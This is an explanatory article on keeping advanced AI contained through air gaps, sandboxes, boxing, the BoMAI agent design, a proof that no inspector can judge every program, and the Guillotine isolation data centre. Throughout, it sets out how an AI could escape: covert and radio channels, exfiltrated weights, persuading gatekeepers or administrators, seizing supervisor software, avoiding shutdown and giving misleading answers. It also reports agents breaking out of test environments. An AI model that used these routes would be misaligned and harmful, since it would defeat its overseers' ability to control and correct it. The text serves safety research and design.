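# Containing advanced AI through physical isolation and dependence on humans

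## What physical isolation and dependence are meant to achieve

Containment means limiting what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can affect, whatever its goals are. Alignment is the attempt to give the system goals that people find acceptable. Most people who work on the problem want both, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a trained system will do in a new situation by inspecting it. Containment should work even if alignment has failed and nobody has noticed.

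An AI could break out of its test environment without being malicious. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks) that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and whose only objective is a high score. Human players already use bugs in the game to run their own code, which lets them set the score to the largest number its memory field can hold. A capable enough AGI might find those bugs too, then discover that the software around the game can register an even larger number, and then find a flaw in that software. It would then be running code on a real server, after two break-outs that each raised its score enormously, though nobody gave it the goal of escaping. Developers would want to test such a system before using it, but the tests that would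 show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe, and containment is meant to make it safe to run them.

Physical containment takes two forms, isolation and dependence. Isolation limits what an AI can reach by running it on computers with no outside connection, perhaps in a shielded room. If the AI also depends on people for electricity, spare parts or permission to run, they can stop it by withholding them. *Superintelligence 13*, notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), includes a simple version of this second idea from the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to pulling the plug by hand, if necessary at the power station.

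*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies the same idea to emergency response. It uses "containment" to mean stopping an incident already under way by targeting the infrastructure the AI depends on. The AI may survive, as long as it can no longer operate freely. This is difficult because some of that infrastructure is enough by itself to keep a system running locally after it has lost its global reach. Isolation therefore has to succeed before an incident, whereas dependence can still help afterwards. Neither is as simple as an off switch. Babcock and colleagues accept that people can power down today's software, but point out that a system that understands its situation could look for ways to avoid being shut down.

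### Sandboxes and air gaps

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Sandbox* describes a restricted software environment in which a program can use only authorised resources and usually cannot access the file system or the network. The machine running the sandbox typically does have a network connection. Only software keeps the program from using that connection, and software has bugs. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) checked common sandboxes and virtual machines (software that runs one operating system inside another) against a public database of security flaws, and found that every major product checked had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years.

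An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside world. The Committee on National Security Systems (2015), whose glossary sets terms for US government agencies, specifies more precisely that the two systems have no physical connection and that data passes between them only manually, under human control. NIST's *logical perimeter* entry draws a system's boundary around all the intended users who receive its output without reliable human review, and gives "air gap" as a common name for the point where that review happens. By that definition, a disconnected machine's perimeter includes everyone who acts on its printouts without such a review.

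A channel is any route by which information or influence enters or leaves a contained system, and an air gap leaves several open. Operators type questions and read the answers. People use removable media to bring in updates and training data and to take results away. Technicians come in to replace failed parts. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may create an unplanned connection to get past a technical problem. The output is also a channel, since a picture can contain a hidden message or data that attacks the program that displays it.

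Computers also give off unintended signals. A program could in principle change its hardware's radio interference or pattern of power consumption by adjusting what it computes. Shielding exists, but in 2016 its main users were military. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) says the physical box would have to stop electromagnetic, acoustic and thermal leaks, but it leaves the engineering of that box out of scope, although the proposal relies on keeping many superintelligent systems isolated.

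### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before any AI needed containing. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a service program owned by someone else and wants to be sure that the program does not pass the data to its owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and listed ways the data could leak. The program could store the data until its owner next called it, write the data to a file, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also vary how much it computed relative to how often it used the disk, while another program on the same machine detected the resulting changes in system speed.

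He sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which the designers never intended to carry information. Covert channels are the most troublesome. A channel made of slowdowns is noisy, but codes from information theory can still get a message through, only more slowly, as long as the slowdowns have any effect at all.

Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, would be enough to prevent leaks. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since it would rule out even routine requests to the operating system, which can leak information. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be confined or trusted. The customer must determine what goes into the bill and into the covert channels, and the operating system must enforce those choices, for example by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk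 activity. Because enforcement may be burdensome, he suggested capping the rate of leakage as a less demanding option for customers willing to tolerate some.

Limiting the speed of a covert channel protects a model's weights well but does little to protect people from harmful messages. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. If the weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, a covert channel that carries one bit per second would need about 250,000 years to leak them. The same channel could deliver a hundred-character message in under fourteen minutes.

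AI containment differs from the problem Lampson described, in which a service program could leak secrets to its owner. An AI might do harm without an accomplice, for example through the advice it gives. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described the ideal container as a "leakproof singularity", in which people would create AI inside a simulated world that nothing could leave. He concluded that this ideal was impossible, or at least pointless, because people must observe the AI to get anything from it, and observation already lets information out. Information must not leak in either, because a system that has read human texts can model human psychology and work out what would persuade its keepers. Even quirks in the design of the simulated world give it clues. Chalmers still favoured simulated worlds for early and weaker systems, which are more likely to stay contained.

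Most people now call the approach boxing, a term in use before Bostrom's book, which divides it into two kinds. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains them by describing an AI as something that takes in information, processes it, and acts. Physical boxing removes means of action such as robot arms, and might add a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Informational boxing restricts what flows in and out, at the extreme to typed questions with yes-or-no answers. Bostrom thought that physical boxes could have subtle weaknesses and give their builders a false sense of security. He also doubted informational boxes, because the humans who communicate with the system can be manipulated. They become gatekeepers, with the authority to let the system out or give it more access, and they are still needed when the two kinds of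 boxing are combined.

### What a container has to do

Babcock and colleagues turned these discussions into something closer to an engineering specification. They wanted a container in which researchers could test an AGI of unknown motives and still believe the results, and they set six requirements:

- It prevents unintended channels, which covers internet access but also radio interference and files left over from an earlier test.
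- It protects logs and debugging information, so that researchers see the computation that actually happened and not a version the AI has chosen to show.
- It supports reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the system down when something looks wrong. The AI should be able neither to remove these nor to study them in detail.
- It makes runs reproducible: the same inputs and the same random seed give the same behaviour, so that researchers can examine a strange result again.
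- It allows a secure reset, which restores the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It keeps simultaneous experiments from communicating with one another.

An air gap helps with part of the first item and barely helps with the other five. A disconnected AI could still falsify its own test results or leave something behind in the firmware, a device's low-level software. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommended layers of different defences, combined with intrusion detection, so that an attempt on one layer would alert the developers before it reached the next. In the 2017 guidelines, they added that containment is a tool for developing systems with more robust safety properties, such as an AI that helps its makers find and fix its faults, and not a long-term solution.

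### The price of a closed box

A system with no channels is useless, but every useful channel carries risk. Most of the disagreement about containment is over how to settle this central trade-off. Babcock and colleagues graded the options by cost. Heavy containment, which one might trust against a superintelligence, could mean letting the AI answer only a handful of yes-or-no questions or putting its data centre somewhere very hard to reach. Light containment covers firewalls, sandboxes and virtual machines, which researchers will accept because they are convenient. Intermediate measures, such as using specialised hardware or preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, keep costs within the same order of magnitude.

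They expected that teams in a race would refuse the heavy measures, since anyone who adopted them would fall behind. They also worried that if a container was secure but annoying, a researcher would eventually break something critical to get around it.

The trade-off remains even with formal methods. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a software layer that stands between an AI and the world and allows only actions on a fixed list, with a proof that the layer's specification rules out everything else. Within the boundary it models, the guarantee does not weaken as the AI becomes more capable. It fails if the running code departs from the specification, or if the specification omits something that matters. A narrow list of actions gives a strong guarantee, but if the list includes a general command line, the guarantee is only as strong as the restrictions on that command line. Developers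 want their AI agents to have command lines because the agents use them to get work done. The proof does not cover whether the AI's answers are honest or manipulative.

Adding boxes also has a drawback, acknowledged in the multi-box proposal: keeping many different superintelligences raises the chance that at least one escapes. If each of *n* boxes fails independently with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so twenty boxes with a 1% risk each give about 18%.

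### Four ways to fail

People tend to call every failure of containment an escape, which blurs who did what and what might have prevented it.

An AI can break out by using technical means to get past a technical barrier, as AI agents did in 2026 when they reached the internet from test environments. The natural response is to build better barriers and detect breakouts earlier. After a breakout, the original system may still be on its developers' machines, where they can switch it off.

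Exfiltration is the copying of model weights or other data out of a protected system. A thief, an insider or the AI itself could do it, and switching off the original model does not affect the copy. AI companies' safety policies give exfiltration a good deal of attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores those policies, quotes a definition of containment measures as "largely information security measures" that control access to the model. For loss-of-control risks, the definition also includes containing an AI agent. Under this definition, a company can report progress on containment when it has mainly made its model harder to steal.

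An AI can also persuade a gatekeeper to let it out, even when the container works as designed. This has happened in role-playing experiments in which a human played the AI. The gatekeeper may not even know they are freeing it, because, as Babcock and colleagues note, the action that does so may look harmless, especially to someone who doesn't understand the significance of plugging a particular thing in.

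Finally, people can choose to release an AI without being tricked into it. An employee might do it for ideological reasons, or a company might connect its system to the internet because customers will pay for a connected one. Physical isolation doesn't help when the people who control it want to end it. Competition gives owners a reason to do so because, as *Superintelligence 13* observes, somebody else's unconstrained AI may overtake the isolated one.

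Anyone proposing to isolate an AI or keep it dependent on humans has to answer four questions. The first is what the measure would stop. An air gap blocks copying over the internet but does little to stop the AI from persuading the people who read its answers. The second is what the measure assumes. A plan to cut the power assumes that the AI runs only where people can cut it. The third is what developers would have to give up, and whether those with rivals would accept that. The fourth is whether the measure still works as the AI grows more capable. Removing a network cable closes that connection however capable the system is, although a more capable one may find a way to use the radio noise its hardware emits. How well a gatekeeper's judgement holds up depends on what the AI has learned about people.

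## What has been proved for and against containment

Most arguments about boxing an AI rest on scenarios, but two papers offer theorems. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an AI that, under certain assumptions, ends up with no reason to affect anything outside its room. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. Both proofs can be right, because the first is about one agent in one kind of room and the second is about whether anyone could inspect every possible program.

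### A room that ends the episode

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. If people give reward only for good work, a weak agent has to do good work to get it. A strong enough agent could instead seize control of whatever delivers the reward and stop people from interfering. Cohen and colleagues call this reward hijacking. They consider it the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser, so they looked for a setting in which it would not bring the agent more reward.

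BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, is an agent that runs on a disconnected computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent acts only by printing text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the room's only door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit. The next episode starts when an operator comes in and the door locks again.

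In notation, episode *i* has *m* steps. At step *j* the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward *r*<sub>(*i*,*j*)</sub>. It has a huge collection of world models, each written ν, that predict observations and rewards from the history so far and the agent's next action. Each model starts with a prior weight *w*(ν), which the agent updates by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. At the start of an episode the agent takes the single most probable model, ν̂, and follows the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises

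*V*(π) = E<sub>ν̂,π</sub>[ *r*<sub>(*i*,0)</sub> + *r*<sub>(*i*,1)</sub> + … + *r*<sub>(*i*,*m*−1)</sub> ]

where E means the expected value. The sum stops at the last step of the current episode, which is why the agent is called myopic.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per step. The agent also sees a plan that earns only 0.5 per step for the first four steps, but then gets the operator to leave and set up something outside. That device or program would seize the reward channel and set the reward to its maximum of 1 for each of the next million steps.

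| Plan | What BoMAI counts | What an agent that also values the next million steps counts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 8 + 800,000 = 800,008 |
| Seize the reward channel | 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0 = 2 | 2 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,002 |

The far-sighted agent seizes the channel, while BoMAI keeps working. Extending the reward for seizing it to a billion steps doesn't change BoMAI's choice, because none of those steps count toward the total it maximizes.

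The walls are meant to stop the operator from acting as a go-between during the episode. If a message could go out and its effects could come back before step ten, outside events could raise the reward, and BoMAI would have a reason to cause them. A leak that only runs outward would defeat confinement in Lampson's sense but would not create this motive.

BoMAI's reward doesn't penalize outside effects either. If two answers both get a reward of 8 and one would cause a disaster after the operator goes home, the algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily, and if the disastrous answer gets 8.1, it chooses that one.

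Cohen and colleagues also outline a design for the room, which they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage around it. The operator types by blocking laser beams and cannot reach the computer. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation with the operator inside. They estimate that this risk to the operator is well below that of coal mining. The hardest part to design is the solid support under the glass box, because sound can travel through it. They suggest cancelling the sound and masking the rest with noise, but do not work out the engineering. They dismiss neutrinos as a concern because a human body blocks only about one every few years.

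### What the theorems establish

An agent has to try things to find out what works, which is dangerous if it is very capable. In Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), which offered cash prizes for criticism of an early draft, he explained that a curious enough agent would have to "try killing everyone just to check" that this was not a cheat code. BoMAI therefore never explores by itself. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions. The probability of such an episode is

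*p*<sub>exp</sub> = min{1, η × IG}

where η is a constant and IG is the expected information gain, a measure of how far the agent expects a mentor-led episode to shift its beliefs about the world and about the mentor. With η = 2, an expected gain of 0.05 gives a 10% chance of calling the mentor, and a gain of 0.5 or more makes it certain.

The first theorem limits how much the agent needs the mentor. Write μ for the true environment, π<sup>h</sup> for the mentor's policy and Ent(*w*) for the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty. Then

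E[ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>exp</sub>(*i*)² ] ≤ η · Ent(*w*) / ( *w*(π<sup>h</sup>) · *w*(μ) ) < ∞

The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and exploration reduces it at a rate that grows with the square of *p*<sub>exp</sub>, the probability of calling the mentor. The sum of these squares over time is therefore finite, so the probability falls towards zero.

The second and third theorems show that the agent's predictions about an episode converge on the true probabilities, whether the mentor or BoMAI is choosing the actions. The fourth compares rewards. With probability 1,

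lim inf<sub>*i*→∞</sub> [ *V*(BoMAI) − *V*(mentor) ] ≥ 0

so in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence and suspect that the agent would go far beyond it.

These results assume that the true environment is among the agent's world models and the mentor's true policy is among the policies it considers. For that to be plausible, the agent has to consider models as complicated as the world. Nobody could run such an agent, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as "wildly intractable". They hope that people who build practical general AI will be able to copy the features that make BoMAI unambitious.

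The fifth theorem is about safety. Roughly, a world model is benign if nothing the agent causes outside the room can feed back into the reward for the same episode. The theorem states that

lim<sub>β→0</sub> P[ there is an episode *i*<sub>0</sub> after which ν̂ is always benign ] = 1

where β sets the strength of a penalty on models that use a lot of memory.

### The assumption about memory

The agent needs that penalty because the rewards for an episode, though final once the door opens, are stored in a computer whose memory somebody could later alter. BoMAI might consider two models. In one, the reward is the number the operator typed, and in the other it is whatever number the computer ends up storing, which a helper outside could raise afterwards. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both models predict the same observations, so which one BoMAI favors depends on its prior.

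Cohen and colleagues therefore based the prior on memory use. Each world model is a simple computer with only ℓ memory cells during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, with β between 0 and 1. A benign model can pause its simulation of the outside world during an episode and update it afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current reward must compute those events during the episode, using the limited memory.

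Suppose the tampering model needs twenty more cells than the benign one. With β = 0.5, the penalty reduces its relative weight by a factor of about a million. With β = 0.9, the factor is only about eight, so if the tampering model had a simpler program and the rest of the prior gave it a thousand times more weight, it would still outweigh the benign model. The theorem takes the limit as β goes to zero because nobody knows the real numbers.

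A harsher penalty also reduces the weight of the true model, *w*(μ), which is in the denominator of the bound on exploration. Halving β roughly doubles that bound once for every memory cell the true model uses. A penalty harsh enough for the safety theorem to apply therefore weakens the guarantee that BoMAI will soon stop needing its mentor.

All this depends on Cohen and colleagues' Space Requirements Assumption, that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one. They looked for evidence in ten standard reinforcement-learning tasks, comparing the number of variables that describe each task with the width of the smallest neural network that did well on it. Width mostly rose with the number of variables, but not consistently. A task with two variables needed 20 units, the task with three needed only eight, and the two largest tasks, with 24 variables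 each, needed 400 and 1,600. Comparing one environment with a larger one that contains it would be more relevant, but they found no data on that, and they do not claim to have settled the question.

The assumption also covers more cases than the intuition behind it. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a revised version of the work, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) note that a model that isn't benign may not represent anything recognisable. It seems reasonable that simulating a room and the world takes more memory than simulating the room alone, but it is much less clear that the assumption holds for every strange program that happens to predict well.

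### Safe only in the limit

The safety theorem guarantees that some episode *i*<sub>0</sub> exists but gives no way to calculate it, so it might be the tenth or the ten-billionth. Before then, BoMAI could act on a model that is not benign, and a single catastrophe in that period would make any later safety irrelevant. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that this kind of safety is easier to prove than it looks, assuming nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time.

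Christiano's explanation was that a bad model loses probability each time it leads the agent to act and its prediction fails, so it can mislead the agent only a finite number of times. An agent that tampered with its memory a few times, and learned that this brought no benefit, could satisfy the same kind of limit theorem. Cohen replied that his proof did not require the agent to try tampering first. They were discussing the early draft, which had a different prior and needed an "amnesia antechamber" for the operator. The published version removed the antechamber, but its theorem still puts no upper limit on *i*<sub>0</sub>.

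For the period before the limit, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make plans there. Mentors could reinforce this lesson. Cohen and colleagues call the argument hand-waving, but a developer could test what it describes on weaker agents.

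Other objections would apply even in the limit. Christiano pointed out that BoMAI produces answers that look good to a human but may not be good, and that anyone relying on it would fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Wei Dai, who won several of the prizes, gave the example of a patient who asks whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI gets more reward by saying no, because the episode ends if the patient rushes out. He also worried that an answer designed to win over the operator could do harm when the operator repeated it outside, even though the agent had not aimed to cause that harm.

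Cohen answered most of this by arguing that an unambitious agent can be wrong without being dangerous, so people can keep adjusting the set-up. They can ask for a research proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next, and become better judges each time. Wei Dai replied that the counterargument is also optimised to sound convincing, so the operator needs a reply to it, then a reply to that, and ends up searching an exponentially growing tree of arguments by hand.

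Cohen and colleagues later proposed two variants to address this problem. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other scores the agent on how well the operator can predict real events after reading its answers. Both variants are meant to make the answers more reliable, and both still depend on the box.

### Why nobody can inspect every program

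Alfonseca and colleagues build on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine in a finite time, for every program *T* and input *I*, whether *T* will eventually stop when run on *I*. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

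They treat a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes in *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the result. To contain it, people need a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which decides whether running *R* on *D* would harm humans. A second function, Control, blocks the program if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. The proof shows that Harm cannot exist:

1. Suppose that Harm does exist and gives the right answer for every program and input in a finite time.
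2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* and then runs a routine that is certain to harm people.
3. *T* cannot hurt anyone, because it runs in isolation from the outside world. HaltHarm is therefore harmful only if it reaches the second routine, which happens exactly when *T* stops.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, *T* stops. If it is no, *T* runs for ever.
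5. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published a reply the month after the paper appeared. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. This doesn't rule out judging a particular program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have proved that whole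 operating systems are correctly implemented. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the containment specification with Babcock and is generally pessimistic about controlling AI, accepts the same limit. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) credits Alfonseca's group with a proof that containment is unsolvable, "but only for arbitrary programs". It also reports that researchers generally believe confinement is impossible to maintain, an opinion that the halting argument does not prove.

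### What the halting argument leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable only if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Without the second requirement, a switch that blocks everything would meet the definition.

An inspector could spend an hour searching for a proof that a program is safe and block the program if the search fails. This inspector always reaches a decision, and never lets a harmful program through as long as the proofs are sound and the definition of harm is right, but it blocks some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best people can hope for is a small but positive error rate. Their proof does not rule out an inspector whose only errors are blocking harmless programs.

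They reply that this would be of little use. Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, works for restricted classes of programs such as those that schedule trains. A machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and would take the state of the world as input. CSER answers that a system need not run arbitrary programs to surpass people at everything they routinely do, so its builders could design it not to. That is logically right, but it has the same drawback as denying an agent a command line, because current AI agents do much of their work by writing and running new code.

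In practice, checking whether an AI is safe is hard because nobody has a precise definition of "harms humans" to check it against, and nobody understands a large neural network well enough to predict everything it will do. These obstacles differ from the one in the theorem. A single pass through a neural network always finishes after a fixed number of operations, so nobody needs to solve the halting problem to know that it stops. CSER also accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences even if predicting them is possible in principle.

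Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard inspection is. A busy beaver is a machine that writes at least as many symbols on a blank tape before stopping as any other machine with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers, but particular cases can be solved. When the paper came out, mathematicians had identified them only for machines with fewer than five states. In 2024, after 35 years of work, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that the best machine known since 1989 is a busy beaver.

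The argument does not rule out physical isolation. It even relies on it, since step 3 works only if a program running cut off from the world cannot hurt anyone. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that complete isolation, for example in a Faraday cage, is an option, but object that it would give up the benefits of a superintelligence. Babcock and colleagues described the same trade-off, and computability theory adds nothing to it.

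### Walls that shape incentives and limits on inspection

The two papers address different problems. Cohen and colleagues specify the program, BoMAI, so no one has to inspect an unknown one. They use the walls of its room to determine which actions earn reward, so that a capable agent that understands its situation has less reason to interfere with the outside world. A better inspector would not repair a leak in that room. Alfonseca and colleagues ask what an inspector could find out about a program that could be anything, and thicker walls would not help with that.

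BoMAI also shows a limit of the halting argument. It has to consider an unlimited number of world models, each a very general kind of computer, but Cohen's group could still prove something about how it would behave because they were reasoning about one design whose objective they had written down. Their theorem falls well short of proving that BoMAI is harmless, though the halting argument doesn't rule out such a proof.

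Neither result transfers easily to the AI systems that companies train today. Rewarding a neural network only within episodes does not guarantee that the trained network will value reward or ignore everything after the episode ends. During the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen accepted that a practical approximation of BoMAI might lose its safety property, most plausibly by giving rise to unintended goal-seeking processes inside the system.

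A developer could copy the room anyway, end each session when the door opens, and never reward a system for anything that happens later. If the system does pursue its reward, this removes one motive for trying to influence the outside world. But nobody could consult the AI over a network, and the quality of its work would be limited by what an operator can judge before leaving the room.

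## Guillotine, a design for a data centre that can be cut off

BoMAI works only for someone who sits in the room with it, but most people who pay for AI want to reach it over a network. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) therefore assumes a connected AI and describes a data centre in which people could cut the AI off in increasingly severe ways. Mickens presented the design at HotOS, a small workshop where operating-systems researchers discuss early or controversial ideas. One attendee remembered the talk as a mix of humour and apocalyptic threats (charlycst, 2025, *hotos 25*).

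A hypervisor is normally software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and decides which hardware each can use. Mickens and colleagues extend the word to cover four layers: supervisor software, specially designed processors, physical switches and a set of laws. Their design applies to a model that has finished training and is in use. They assume the model may study its container for weaknesses or try to make itself more intelligent.

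### Separate processors and controlled ports

On an ordinary server, a hypervisor shares a processor with the programs it supervises, so information can leak between them through the processor's caches. Guillotine gives the model its own processor cores and memory, with no wiring to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, wipe its caches or power it down. It can also stop the model from adding new machine code, which is meant to hinder self-improvement. But an interpreter already in memory could still run scripts that the model stores as data.

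The model reaches everything else through ports, each giving access to one device. It writes a request into a shared area of memory and alerts a supervisor core, which examines the request, carries it out if it seems reasonable, and returns the result. The model must use ports even to reach the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most of its computation. When the supervisor opens an internet connection, it identifies itself as a Guillotine machine so that the computer at the other end can treat the connection as suspect. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine machines, to keep dangerous models from improving one another. However, two models could still exchange messages through an ordinary website.

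### Six levels of isolation

| Level | What happens | Physical work needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model can send and receive anything through monitored ports | None |
| Probation | The supervisor restricts inputs or outputs, keeps more detailed logs, or both | None |
| Severed | The supervisor closes every port but leaves the model's cores running | None |
| Offline | All cores lose power, including the supervisor's, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
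| Decapitation | As offline, but the switches damage the cables | Replace the cables by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the processors, cables and cooling | Rebuild the site |

The severed level is best for an investigation because the model's memory stays readable and the supervisor can feed the model simulated inputs to see how it reacts. Going offline erases whatever was only in working memory. But if the AI has already taken over the supervisor software, administrators can't rely on that software to close the ports. If they suspect this, they would have to go offline and lose some evidence to be sure of the disconnection, since software can't reconnect an unplugged cable.

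Guillotine is air-gapped only from the offline level onwards, because a model at the standard level can send network traffic. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard research centre that Mickens directs, nonetheless describes the design as air-gapped. The levels also control only what is on the site. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutdown is relatively straightforward while an AI runs only in data centres, and much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

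The two destructive levels mostly make it harder for people to reverse their decision. Someone the AI has persuaded can plug a cable back in within minutes, but replacing damaged cables takes longer and is harder to hide. The switches would also have to disconnect batteries and generators. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost grid power.

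Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing the AI down, which would fit between probation and severed. They simulated an NVIDIA A100 GPU and restricted its use of its own fast memory. Cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%, so an hour's work could take five hours. Slowing the AI would give investigators time when the evidence is ambiguous, without stopping everything else on the chip, but it would do little against harm that takes only a short message.

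Mickens and colleagues do not specify what evidence should trigger each level. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this as an open problem for any AI off switch with several settings.

### Three votes to tighten, five to loosen

Seven administrators control the isolation levels from a console. Three of them can move the system to a stricter level, but loosening it takes five. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys, enforces these thresholds. The supervisor software can tighten isolation by itself but can never loosen it. Mickens and colleagues chose the thresholds to favour safety and to cope with an AI that has won over some of the administrators.

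Suppose an AI has a probability *p* of persuading each administrator, independently of the others. The probability that it persuades at least five is

P(5 or more) = 21*p*<sup>5</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + 7*p*<sup>6</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>7</sup>

where 21 and 7 are the numbers of ways to choose five and six people out of seven. With *p* = 0.2, the terms are about 0.00430, 0.00036 and 0.00001, which add up to 0.47%. A single gatekeeper would give in 20% of the time, and a simple majority of the seven 3.3% of the time.

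Five persuaded administrators can vote to loosen isolation. They can also block a vote to tighten it, because that takes three votes and there are only two other administrators. The supervisor software could still tighten isolation without a vote, but the five could then vote to loosen it again.

| Chance of persuading each administrator | Chance of persuading three or more | Chance of persuading five or more |
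|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.8% | 0.47% |
| 40% | 58.0% | 9.6% |
| 60% | 90.4% | 42.0% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 85.2% |

The committee helps most against a weak persuader. Doubling the chance of persuading each person from 20% to 40% makes a five-vote majority about twenty times as likely. At 80%, the committee is slightly easier to win over than a single gatekeeper. The 0.47% risk is for one attempt. An AI that could make 150 independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success, although administrators who noticed an attempt would presumably become harder to persuade.

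The middle column matters because three administrators can shut the system down and keep it down, since loosening takes five votes and only four others remain. Mickens and colleagues set no higher threshold for decapitation or immolation, so three people could also destroy the site. A business rival, a hostile government or another AI might want that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists two such risks, illegitimate use of an off switch and a misaligned AI that uses one against other AI systems. If each administrator has a 20% chance of voting as an attacker wants, a saboteur would get three votes about 32 times as often as an AI seeking release would get five. A higher threshold for the destructive levels would reduce this risk and still let three people take the site offline.

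All these figures assume that the administrators decide independently, which is doubtful. They look at the same console, probably have similar training, and may work for the same company. If an argument persuades either all of them or none, and it works 20% of the time, the chance of five votes is 20%, about 43 times the original 0.47%. Even a 1% chance that some argument would persuade everyone raises the total risk from 0.47% to about 1.5%, if the administrators otherwise decide independently as before.

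Computer scientists know this problem from systems in which several machines vote. In another talk at the same workshop, as charlycst describes it, Reginald Frank of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that systems designed to tolerate a fixed number of failures ignore how machines fail together. Frank's group suggested taking failure probabilities into account, perhaps by requiring more votes during a software update, when many machines are at risk at once. Mickens and colleagues do not specify who Guillotine's seven administrators would be. Applying Frank's idea might mean choosing them from organisations with different interests and not letting them confer before voting.

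The AI could also bypass the committee's votes by persuading a technician to attach a new cable or an extra computer. To guard against this, Guillotine relies on enclosures that reveal tampering and on periodic inspections that also look for unauthorised equipment.

### The heartbeat as a dead man's switch

The console and the supervisor cores regularly exchange heartbeat signals. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline, so an AI that cut the administrators' connection to prevent a shutdown would cause one. The supervisor also restarts into the offline state if it detects an unexpected error in its own software or hardware.

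Guillotine's heartbeat resembles a dead man's switch, which stops a machine unless a person keeps signalling that it may continue, but the heartbeat passes between machines. If all seven administrators left, or could no longer get into the building, a working console could keep sending the signal indefinitely. Confirming that people still agree would require them to renew their permission themselves, as with chip licences that expire. Mickens and colleagues also do not specify what would operate the cable switches, which the console normally controls, if the console failed.

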